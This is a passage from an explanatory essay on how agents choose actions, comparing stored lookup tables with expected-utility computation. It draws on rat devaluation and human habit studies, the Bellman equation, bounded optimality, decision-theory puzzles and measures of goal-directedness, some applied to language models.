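Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered no food, so they couldn't learn from new presses that it now produced something unpleasant. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Since both groups had acquired an aversion, feeling ill in general doesn't explain the difference. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

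In a Q-learning table, the illness would lower the value of eating the pellets but leave the row for the lever unchanged, because the rat was not pressing the lever when it fell ill. Both groups should therefore have pressed equally often at first. Instead, the rats seem to have evaluated pressing using a model of its consequences, combining the knowledge that pressing produces pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad.

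Some of the knowledge that goes into this evaluation may depend on direct experience. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, a single pairing of sucrose with illness reduced lever pressing only if the rats then tasted the sucrose again. However, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found a reduction without a second taste.

To find out why, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats performed the second action less often whether or not they had tasted the sucrose again, but they performed the first less often only if they had tasted it. So a rat can know what an action leads to and still act on an outdated estimate of the outcome's value.

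These experiments count against particular rules for rewriting entries but not against the table description in general, because a history table can list less lever pressing in the rows where illness followed the pellets.

### Habits

With more training, rats sometimes do behave as if they were following a stored entry. In a follow-up study, Adams (1982) let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing the lever and others 500. After he devalued the food, the first group pressed less but the second group carried on as before. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the action whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. The usual explanation is that animals have both a goal-directed system, which evaluates outcomes, and a habit system, which gradually takes over with repetition.

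Extended training doesn't always make behaviour habitual, even in rats. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, trained rats on schedules where the number of rewards depended on the number of presses. The rats' behaviour remained sensitive to the outcome and seemed to become more so with training. Habits may develop more easily on schedules where rewards become available after a certain time, so that pressing faster earns little extra.

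The effect of repetition is much harder to find in people. The main positive result comes from a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, in which 31 participants pressed keys for snacks. One group trained for a day and the other for three days. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

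*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce habits through extra training. The last two repeated Tricomi's study.

| Task | Participants | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
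| Press keys for points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

None of the five experiments showed that more training made people less sensitive to the outcome. In the shock experiment, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Participants reduced their presses for that side by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other side, and the two training groups did not differ significantly. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with an intermediate amount.

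Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that repetition made no difference to habitual responding, although participants reported that their responses felt more automatic. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding prevents the reward instead of producing it, but this did not reveal habits either.

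Two more replications of Tricomi's study, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training. But most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further training adds little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people simply still wanted the snack. They ran a version in which 107 participants earned money by collecting gold bars and diamonds. After one or three days of training, participants learned that one of the two would now cost them money. The length of training again had no significant effect on how much they adjusted. A statistical analysis classified 71 of the 107 as having clearly changed their behaviour, and the share was larger after three days of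 training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55).

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one day is enough to form a strong habit, at least in the money version. In the two earlier data sets, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less tended to adjust their behaviour less. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so incomplete devaluation probably doesn't explain all the persistent pressing. An explicit warning about losing money may also encourage people to think about outcomes in a way that being full does not. De Wit and colleagues had raised a similar concern about their own experiment with points.

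Three days may be too few to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. Or people may form habits in these experiments but override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues review some direct evidence for this from experiments that control how long people have to respond. Participants produced the habitual response when they had to respond very quickly, but chose according to their goals when they had more time.

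## Why agents compute expected utility instead of storing every answer

The experiments on goals and habits suggest that animals sometimes repeat a stored response and sometimes work out what to do from the likely consequences. An agent with unlimited memory and a perfect designer wouldn't need to work anything out, because the right action would already be in its table. Real agents can't store such a table, but in many problems they don't need it. The best action in one row often doesn't depend on the actions in the others, so an agent can work out each row only when it encounters the situation that row covers.

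### The best entry in each row

Suppose a commuter looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to take an umbrella. The commuter loses one point for carrying it and five for getting wet.

| Sky | How often | Chance of rain | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Cloudy | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | −4 |

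With two actions and three rows, there are eight possible policies. The commuter could calculate the average score of all eight and pick the best, but it is quicker to pick the better action in each row, and the result is the same. To see why, write P(s) for the probability of situation s, π(s) for the action that the table lists there, and EU(a | s) for the expected utility of action a in that situation. The expected utility of the whole table is

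EU(π) = Σ P(s) × EU(π(s) | s), summed over all situations s.

Each entry appears in exactly one term. Changing the entry for a dark sky changes the term for dark skies and no other, so the sum is largest when every term is as large as possible. P(s) multiplies the value of every action in a row by the same number, so it makes no difference to which action is best. The best entry is therefore

π*(s) = the action a with the highest EU(a | s).

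The commuter should leave the umbrella at home under a clear sky and take it otherwise. This policy averages −0.625 points a morning, compared with −1 for always taking the umbrella and −1.375 for never taking it.

The derivation assumes that the payoff in a situation depends only on what the agent does in that situation, and that the policy does not affect how likely each situation is.

With A actions and R rows, an agent that compares whole tables must evaluate A^R policies, while one that chooses an action for each row separately needs only A × R evaluations. A commuter who distinguishes 30 kinds of sky and chooses between two actions has about a billion possible policies but only 60 expected utilities to calculate. On any particular morning, the commuter needs only two of these, one for each action.

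1. List the candidate actions.
2. For each action, use the world model to predict the possible outcomes and their probabilities in the current situation.
3. Multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

On a cloudy morning, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 0 = −1.5 and taking it is worth −1, so the commuter takes it. A program that follows these steps can produce every entry of the best table without storing any. But it needs a world model and a utility function, and mistakes in either lead to bad entries. If the commuter wrongly believes that it rains on only 10 per cent of cloudy days, he or she leaves the umbrella at home on those days and the average score falls to −0.775.

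### Looking several steps ahead

Most agents act more than once, and then the payoff of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. The rows are no longer independent, but the dependence runs in only one direction, since later actions cannot change earlier events. An agent can therefore start with the last step and work backwards. The formula for doing this is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

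V(h) = max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, o)], summed over the possible next observations o.

Here V(h) is the highest expected total reward the agent can still earn after history h, r is the reward that comes with the next observation, and V(h, a, o) is the value of the history extended by action a and observation o. After the last step, V is zero. The sum to the right of "max" is the action value of a, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning estimates the same kind of quantity from experience, whereas the Bellman equation calculates it from a model.

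The three-round slot machine from the previous section, whose levers pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, is small enough to solve by hand.

1. Start with the last round. If Left has paid twice, the probability that Left is the better lever is 16/17, so pulling it again pays with probability 0.76. If Left has paid once and failed once, the evidence cancels out and each lever pays with probability 0.5.
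2. Go back to the second round, after Left has paid once. Left now pays with probability 0.68, so pulling it is worth 0.68 × (1 + 0.76) + 0.32 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.36. Pulling Right is worth 0.32 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.68 × (0 + 0.76) = 1.00. The best entry is Left. If Left paid nothing in the first round, the numbers are the same with the levers swapped.
3. In the first round, both levers are worth 0.5 × (1 + 1.36) + 0.5 × (0 + 1.36) = 1.86.

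This matches the average for the seven-row table, so no other table does better on this machine. The calculation also accounts for what the agent learns from each pull, because the value of a longer history already reflects the evidence in it.

### What computing on demand saves

In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) considers an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations that acts once a second for a minute. A table with a row for every history of actions and observations would have (4^60 − 1)/3 rows, or about 4.43 × 10^35, and the agent would use 60 of them. Similarly, someone who plays 10,000 games of chess and makes 40 moves in each would use at most 400,000 of the 10^150 rows that Russell and Norvig estimate for a chess table.

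However, an agent that fills in only the rows it encounters saves memory but not necessarily time. Finding the exact best action for the first second with the Bellman equation requires evaluating the whole tree of histories that could follow, which would take about 1.4 × 10^19 years at a billion rows per second. Ortega considers this amount of computation one of the two main problems with the classical theory of rational agents.

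So the agent also has to avoid evaluating most of the tree. One way is to look only a few steps ahead and use a rough estimate for everything beyond that. Looking five steps ahead involves 341 decision points each time, or at most 20,460 over the whole minute. But the agent may miss a bad outcome six steps away.

An agent can also treat histories as the same situation when their differences don't affect the best choice. The lookup table for a two-lever slot machine with 60 rounds has exactly as many rows as Ortega's example. But a win on Left and a loss on Right are equally strong evidence that Left is better, so the best choice depends only on the number of rounds left and how far the evidence for one lever outweighs the evidence for the other. These two numbers have only 1,830 combinations, so the agent can solve the problem exactly in a fraction of a second.

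Computing actions is also useful when the agent's goals change. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 1,000 rooms, each with up to four exits. A table of directions to one room has 1,000 rows, so directions to every room take a million entries. A map that records where each exit leads has at most 4,000 entries and works for every destination. In general, a lookup table for G goals and R situations stores G × R actions. An agent with a model stores the model once, plus a description of each goal, which here is a room number. If someone locks a door, the robot changes two entries in the map, but a lookup table could need corrections in the directions to hundreds of rooms. However, the robot has to search the map before each trip, checking at most 4,000 exits.

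### Choosing a whole table at once

An agent that works out each action when the time comes will usually behave as if it had chosen the best plan at the start. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) lists conditions under which one might expect this: the agent's basic desires stay the same, it updates its beliefs by conditional probability, and it knows that it updates this way and that it will choose rationally whenever it has a choice.

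Things are different when the payoff in one row depends on the entry in another. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, noticed that this can happen with two copies of the same person. They have the same preferences, but their decisions interact, so analysing those decisions requires game theory.

Wei Dai later gave a clear example. Someone copies a person and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

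| Entry for copy 1 | Entry for copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The expected utility of A in the first row depends on what is in the second. Knowing that copy 2 reasons the same way doesn't help copy 1. If copy 1 assumes that the other will make the same choice, both actions are worth nothing. If it assumes the opposite choice, both are worth $10, and it has to break the tie, say by choosing A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything. Flipping a coin would earn each copy $5 on average.

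Each copy can solve this by evaluating all four tables and picking the best one, breaking ties in a fixed order, before looking up its own number. Both copies then pick the table "1: A, 2: B" and both get $10. Row-by-row reasoning would also work if copy 1 expected B from copy 2 and copy 2 expected A from copy 1, but whoever gave them these expectations would already have chosen the table.

Because of this example, Dai revised his updateless decision theory, a proposal for how agents should choose when others can predict or copy them. The original version picks the action with the highest expected utility, judged before the agent observes anything. The revised version, UDT1.1, picks a whole policy by the same standard. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts about making the theory computable, compares the rows to players in a game who share a goal. Each player can be making the best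 choice given what the others do, while the group still gets a bad result. If the copies earned $1 each for both choosing A, $10 each for both choosing B, and nothing otherwise, neither could improve on "both A" by changing only its own entry.

The best action for a row can even depend on how the agent uses that same row at another time. In a puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, which *The Absent-Minded Driver* discusses, a driver passes up to two intersections that look identical and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the average value is p^2 + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Suppose he follows this plan but recalculates when he reaches an intersection. On this plan, 60 per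 cent of the intersections he meets are first ones. If he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6. This calculation for the row gives him no reason to abandon the plan, but he couldn't have used it to choose 2/3, because both actions have the same value.

Other examples involve predictors. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $10. On heads, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 more in expectation than a policy of refusing. But once the agent has seen tails, paying costs $10 and gains nothing, so an agent that evaluates only the row for tails will refuse. Diffractor favors the policy of paying, but not everyone finds it rational to pay after the coin has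 landed.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the policy affects which situations arise. A predictor rescues someone from the desert only if it expects them to pay $10,000 on reaching town. Someone already in town does better by not paying, but a person whose table lists "don't pay" for that situation never reaches town.

These cases are compatible with leaving most decisions until later, as another post in the series, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, recommends. Its argument assumes that the agent expects an action to be worth at least as much if it decides later as if it commits now. The post mentions two exceptions. An opponent may be able to see the agent's present commitments but be too simple to predict its later choices, or the agent may expect its own later estimates to be predictably wrong.

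Choosing among whole tables also takes an enormous amount of computation. With two actions and two observations, an agent that acts ten times has 1,023 rows if it indexes them by the observations so far. Choosing the action for each row separately takes about 2,000 evaluations, but there are 2^1,023, or about 10^308, whole tables. Diffractor points out that there is no general shortcut, because for any table there is a possible environment that rewards the agent for following exactly that table and punishes every deviation. To do better, an agent has to assume that its environment isn't like this, for example that most rows don't affect each other.

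### What the coherence theorems add

The best-known arguments for expected utility start from an agent's preferences, not the size of a lookup table. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed several axioms for choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Icard (2023) explains in *Resource Rationality* that, under one axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must find some lottery between X and Z exactly as good as Y. This gives a way to measure utility. If X has utility 1, Z has utility 0 and the agent is indifferent between Y and a 70 per cent chance of X (with Z otherwise), then Y has utility 0.7. An agent that satisfies all the axioms chooses as though it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

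Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives the probabilities from preferences as well. Savage describes an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, so each act is a kind of table with one row per state. Under one of the seven axioms that Ortega lists, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, the preference between them depends only on the other states. Savage thus assumes the same row-by-row split that the commuter's umbrella example derived from the formula for expected utility.

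The axiom leads to bad advice if the act influences the state. In an example that Icard takes from Arif Ahmed, a learner can pay for a driving lesson before a test. Most people who take the lesson pass, and most who don't take it fail. If the states are "pass" and "fail", keeping the money is better in both states. But the lesson may well be worth the price, because it makes passing more likely.

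Some critics reject the averaging itself. Icard discusses rules that also penalise variance, so that an agent prefers steady payoffs. Under such a rule, the best action in one row can depend on the actions in other rows, even when each row's payoff depends only on its own action, because the variance of the overall payoff depends on how much the payoffs differ between rows.

Neither theorem covers how an agent reaches its decisions. A table-driven agent with consistent entries satisfies the axioms just as well as one that multiplies utilities by probabilities. An agent that estimates expected utilities from a few random samples may violate the axioms, since it can rank the same two options differently on different occasions. The theorems are a reason to want consistent choices, but agents compute those choices for the practical reasons that complete tables are too large and goals change.

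### The cost of deliberation

Computing answers also uses resources, above all time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) calls an agent perfectly rational if it takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment. Such agents can't exist in complicated environments, because working out an action takes time. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian think this has little practical value, because a chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long to find the right move.

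An agent could instead weigh the benefits of further thought against the delay. The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality, which he defined as maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. But deciding how to deliberate also takes computation, often more than the original decision. An agent that tried to optimise this as well would then have to decide how to deliberate about deliberation, and so on.

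Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing programs instead of actions or lines of thought. A program l running on a machine M produces a policy, which includes doing nothing while the program is still computing. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of this policy in a set of environments E, then the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = the program l that can run on M and has the highest V(l, M, E).

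A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian admit they don't know which.

Researchers have found the best program for a much simpler task, sorting mail. A mail-sorting machine has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives, and it can use any of several recognition procedures that differ in speed and quality. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after that reduction.

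When the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run several procedures in a row. Suppose a fast procedure takes one second and earns 0.4 points on average, while a slow one takes six seconds and earns 0.8. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. The fast procedure alone then earns 0.36 and the slow one alone earns 0.32. Running the fast one and then the slow one earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48, because the machine has a rough answer ready if the letter comes early.

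The computer scientist Sanmay Das agrees that bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents but sees two difficulties. The definition depends on which problems the agent can expect to face, and it isn't obvious how to determine them. Finding the best program is also usually intractable, even for a known set of problems. So bounded optimality moves the hard computation from the agent to its designer, or to evolution or learning.

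Icard uses a similar standard, in which a program's value is its performance minus a penalty for the resources it takes to run. Icard answers the worry about regress by saying that the agent doesn't have to calculate this value. An outside observer uses it to compare programs, and sometimes the best program doesn't deliberate at all.

### Storing some answers and computing others

Bounded optimality ranks programs only by their results, so it favours neither storage nor computation. The best program will often use both. Suppose an agent needs two seconds to work out an action but only 0.01 seconds to look one up. If 1,000 stored rows cover 90 per cent of the situations it meets, its average response time is 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21 seconds. Covering the other 10 per cent could require billions of rows, most of which the agent would never use.

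The stored rows have to describe situations that recur. Complete histories never recur within a single lifetime, because they get longer with every step. A useful store therefore has to ignore most of the past, as an observation table does.

An agent can also store something other than finished actions.

| What the agent stores | What it does when it has to choose | What it must update when its goal changes |
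|---|---|---|
| An action for each situation | Looks up the action | The actions |
| A value for each action in each situation | Picks the highest value | The action values |
| A world model and a value for each situation | Predicts one step ahead and looks up the values there | The situation values |
| A world model and a utility function | Predicts as many steps ahead as it has time for | The utility function |

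Going down the table, the agent does more work when it chooses but has less to relearn when its goals change. Many chess programs look a few moves ahead and then apply a stored rule for judging positions, which puts them close to the third row. A stored action is most useful when the situation is common, the agent has little time and its goals are stable. If its goals change, the agent keeps acting on the old ones until it updates the entry, like the rats that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

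## When it is informative to call a table a utility maximiser

The coherence theorems apply only to agents whose choices satisfy certain axioms. But if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic table maximises some utility function, however pointless the behaviour it lists. An observer therefore can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it is a utility maximiser. The description is informative only if the utility function is simpler than the table or applies to situations the observer hasn't seen yet.

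### Dewey's construction

Dewey (2011), in a draft of *Learning What to Value*, gave a very short proof that any agent can count as a utility maximiser. Take any deterministic table and write A(h) for the action it lists after the observations h. Then define a utility function on histories:

U = 1 if every action in the history is the one that A lists at that point, and U = 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises U must follow the table, because a single deviation permanently reduces its utility to 0. By this standard, a vacuum cleaner that does nothing while both squares stay dirty is a perfect maximiser, and so are the other 255 versions of the four-row table. Dewey concluded that utility maximisers have no characteristic behaviour, since the class includes every agent.

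This utility function is about as long as the table. Given the table, a program for U needs only a few extra lines to compare each action with the listed one. Given U, a program can recover the table by trying every action in each row and keeping the one that leaves utility at 1. The two description lengths therefore differ by at most a constant:

|K(U) − K(A)| ≤ c.

If the table happens to have a short description, so does U, but redescribing the table as a utility function saves nothing further.

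A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action the agent takes doesn't help with prediction either. An observer who has seen 60 rows of a 100-row table knows which actions get utility 1 in those rows, but can't tell which actions get utility 1 in the other 40 until the agent acts.

In a forum debate about whether people have utility functions, Tim Tyler argued that any computable agent has one. A programmer can take any other model of an agent, run it, assign utility 1 to the action it outputs and 0 to all others, and then choose the action with the highest utility. The resulting program is hardly longer than the shortest possible model of the agent.

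One critic called this the "Texas Sharpshooter" utility function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The wrapped program chooses by running a copy of the agent, and the labels it adds afterwards don't affect the choice. Another critic compared the construction to a new file format that stores the same information in a few more bytes and has no advantages.

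Tyler was right that the framework covers all computable behaviour, which answers the objection that a utility function cannot describe human behaviour. But the construction works for every table, so we learn nothing about people from the fact that it works for them. Tyler also acknowledged that a giant lookup table can model any computable agent, and named conciseness as the potential advantage of utility functions, but Dewey's utility function is not concise.

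### A goal in a maze

Suppose an agent lives in a maze of 10 × 10 squares and always takes the shortest route to the exit. A table of its moves has 100 entries and takes about 200 bits, at two bits per move. Naming the exit takes only 7 bits. To turn "reach the exit" into moves, an observer also needs a map of the maze and a search procedure, which is the same for every maze.

The maze has 180 borders between neighbouring squares, so a map that records whether each one is open takes 180 bits. The map and the exit together take 187 bits, barely fewer than the table's 200, and that is before counting the search procedure. If the maze has no loops, the map can also be recovered from the table, because the maze has only 99 openings and the moves from the 99 squares other than the exit each cross a different one. So an observer who has to include the map in the description gains almost nothing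 from knowing the goal.

An observer who can look at the maze can replace the whole table with a general search procedure and the agent's goal, which takes 7 bits to specify. The goal is even more useful when someone moves a wall. The old table has no entries for the altered maze, but the observer can correct the map, repeat the search and predict the agent's move from every square. Covering 1,000 altered mazes would take 100,000 more entries, while the goal would still take 7 bits. These predictions are right only if the agent notices the change. If it keeps walking into the new wall, it was following something more like the old table.

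The maze example suggests that a description in terms of beliefs and utilities is informative if it is shorter than the table or predicts unseen rows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance.

A table that meets one half of the criterion usually meets the other. There are only 100 possible target squares, but 4^20, or about a trillion, ways to fill in 20 rows. If someone filled in those rows at random, the chance that all 20 would fit a shortest route to the same target would be less than one in ten billion. An observer who finds such a fit therefore has good reason to expect the goal to predict the remaining rows too.

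However, a description in terms of goals should compete with the best description that doesn't mention goals, as well as with the table. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" is also much shorter than 100 entries, and it leads out of any maze without loops. A wall-follower enters dead ends that an agent on the shortest route avoids, so an observer can tell the two apart here.

### Many goals for one policy

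Even when it makes sense to describe an agent in terms of goals, it may be unclear which goals to ascribe to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the full policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

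Such a pair exists for every reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples of what they call degenerate pairs:

| Planner | Reward | What this would mean in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing and simply makes these moves |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π lists, 0 for others | The agent wants only to make the moves it makes |
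| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π lists, 0 for others | The agent wants to avoid these moves and always fails |

The second pair is Dewey's construction applied to each row separately.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring pairs with short descriptions doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Given the simplest pair that produces π, we can apply its planner to its reward to get π, then build any of the three degenerate pairs from π. Both steps are short in a reasonable programming language, so each degenerate pair's description is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's.

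Every pair of planner and reward also has a counterpart of similar length in which both are reversed. An agent that wants to reach the exit and plans well behaves identically to one that wants to stay away from it and plans as badly as possible. They make the same moves in altered mazes too, so observing more rows doesn't help tell them apart. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, since they should hold the exit open for the first and block it for the second.

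Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. One critic objected that the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate an equally complex policy. Similarly, the laws of physics and the initial conditions might be the shortest description of everything that happens.

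The critic has a point, but a preference for short descriptions would favour the reasonable pair by only the few bits needed to build a degenerate pair from it. Switching to another programming language can reverse a difference that small. So the criterion can show that describing the agent in terms of goals is useful, but can't establish that the agent really has those goals.

An observer can make progress in inferring an agent's reward by fixing the planner in advance, for example by assuming that the agent usually takes the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot justify them. If the fixed planner is a search procedure, the reward "reach the exit" takes 7 bits to specify, while a Dewey-style reward has to include either the table or a second copy of the search procedure.

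### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) made the comparison quantitative in *Agents and Devices*. They considered a system that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and described it in two ways.

As a device, the system follows a small lookup table. Each row combines its last move with what is directly in front of it. That makes 24 rows and about 2.8 × 10^14 possible tables. As an agent, the system is heading for one of the balloons, knows the map and takes the best move except for occasional errors. Each description averages over its possible versions to give a probability for the observed moves. If M_d is this probability under the device description and M_g is the probability under the agent description, and both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

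P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

This is also a comparison of lengths, because a description that gives the moves probability q makes it possible to encode them in about −log₂ q bits. Converted to bits, the results were:

| Behaviour | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
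| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Going straight to the magenta balloon makes the system about 940 times more likely to be an agent than a device. The detour to the blue balloon also counts as agent behaviour, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive table explains the route even less well. For the system that switches balloons, the agent description takes 44 bits if the goal can change along the way. With a single fixed goal, it takes 133 bits, which is longer than the device description. Neither description explains the random moves, which take only 200 bits to write out directly.

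A purely reactive system can still be easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without searching ahead. Its mechanism is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but its goal is simply to win. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism, "heat when it's too cold", and its goal, "keep the temperature near the target", are about equally simple to describe.

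The scores depend on what each description can include without penalty, which in the grid means the map and the ability to plan for the agent description. If the device description could use any program, it could include a planner too, and its disadvantage would never exceed the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues also considered penalising devices for computing time. But if agents can still plan without penalty, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a penalty for agents as well. They describe the resulting probability as subjective.

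### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a given utility function helps to predict behaviour. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each achievable average utility, find the most random policy that achieves it. This covers every level of competence.
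3. Choose the policy from this set that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms the paper uses). One that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes left scores 0, because the location of the cheese doesn't help predict the mouse's moves.

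Dewey's construction would make this measure uninformative, since the mouse that always goes left would score 1 bit for maximising a utility function that rewards going left. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. A problem remains, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, but they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

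A low score can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at achieving it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these by comparing a model's performance on block-building tasks with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. On its scale, 0 means the model does no better than chance and 1 means it uses its capabilities fully. The measure therefore doesn't penalise a model for building a worse tower because it is poor at measuring blocks.

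*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides evidence on whether goals predict unseen rows. It first estimates how much utility a language model assigns to various outcomes, then asks the model open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The estimated utilities therefore failed to predict many answers, but Dewey's utility function could not have predicted any of them in advance.

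In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents had to reach a goal square in a grid. They chose optimal moves less often in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles. The share of optimal moves also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps away. "Takes the best route to the goal" therefore describes the agents well when they are close to it, but predicting their moves from farther away requires more and more detail about their mistakes.

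*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, whether it relies on observing behaviour or on looking for goals inside a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a mathematical framework for attributing beliefs and goals to any process with inputs and outputs. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), treats the intentional stance as optional and accepts that one system generally has many interpretations as an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks a system's internal states and actions instead of comparing predictions. The states must behave like beliefs about the parts of the world the system can't observe, and the actions must be optimal given those beliefs and a goal.

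A measure can depend on the observer without being arbitrary. In the maze, knowing the goal saves a lot for an observer who has a map and almost nothing for one who doesn't. But all observers with the same map, search procedure and list of possible goals will calculate the same saving.

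## Why a compact model can be learned when a full table cannot

An observer who knows that an agent is heading for some square in a maze can predict its moves from squares the agent has never visited, because there are only 100 possible targets. Similarly, an agent learning its own table finds out the right action for some rows and has to guess the others. How well it can guess depends on how many different tables it considers possible.

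### Guessing the unseen rows

Suppose a policy has three on/off inputs and two actions, 0 and 1, so its table has eight rows. A learner has seen five of the rows, and the right action was 1 every time. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the table. For any unseen row, half of the completions list 0 and half list 1, whatever the other rows contain. Any guess for the three unseen rows, including 1 for all of them, therefore gets an average of 1.5 rows right across the eight completions.

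In the simplest version of the no-free-lunch theorem, all tables are equally likely. If there are k actions, every learner then gets a fraction (k − 1)/k of the unseen rows wrong on average, which is no better than guessing at random. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general form.

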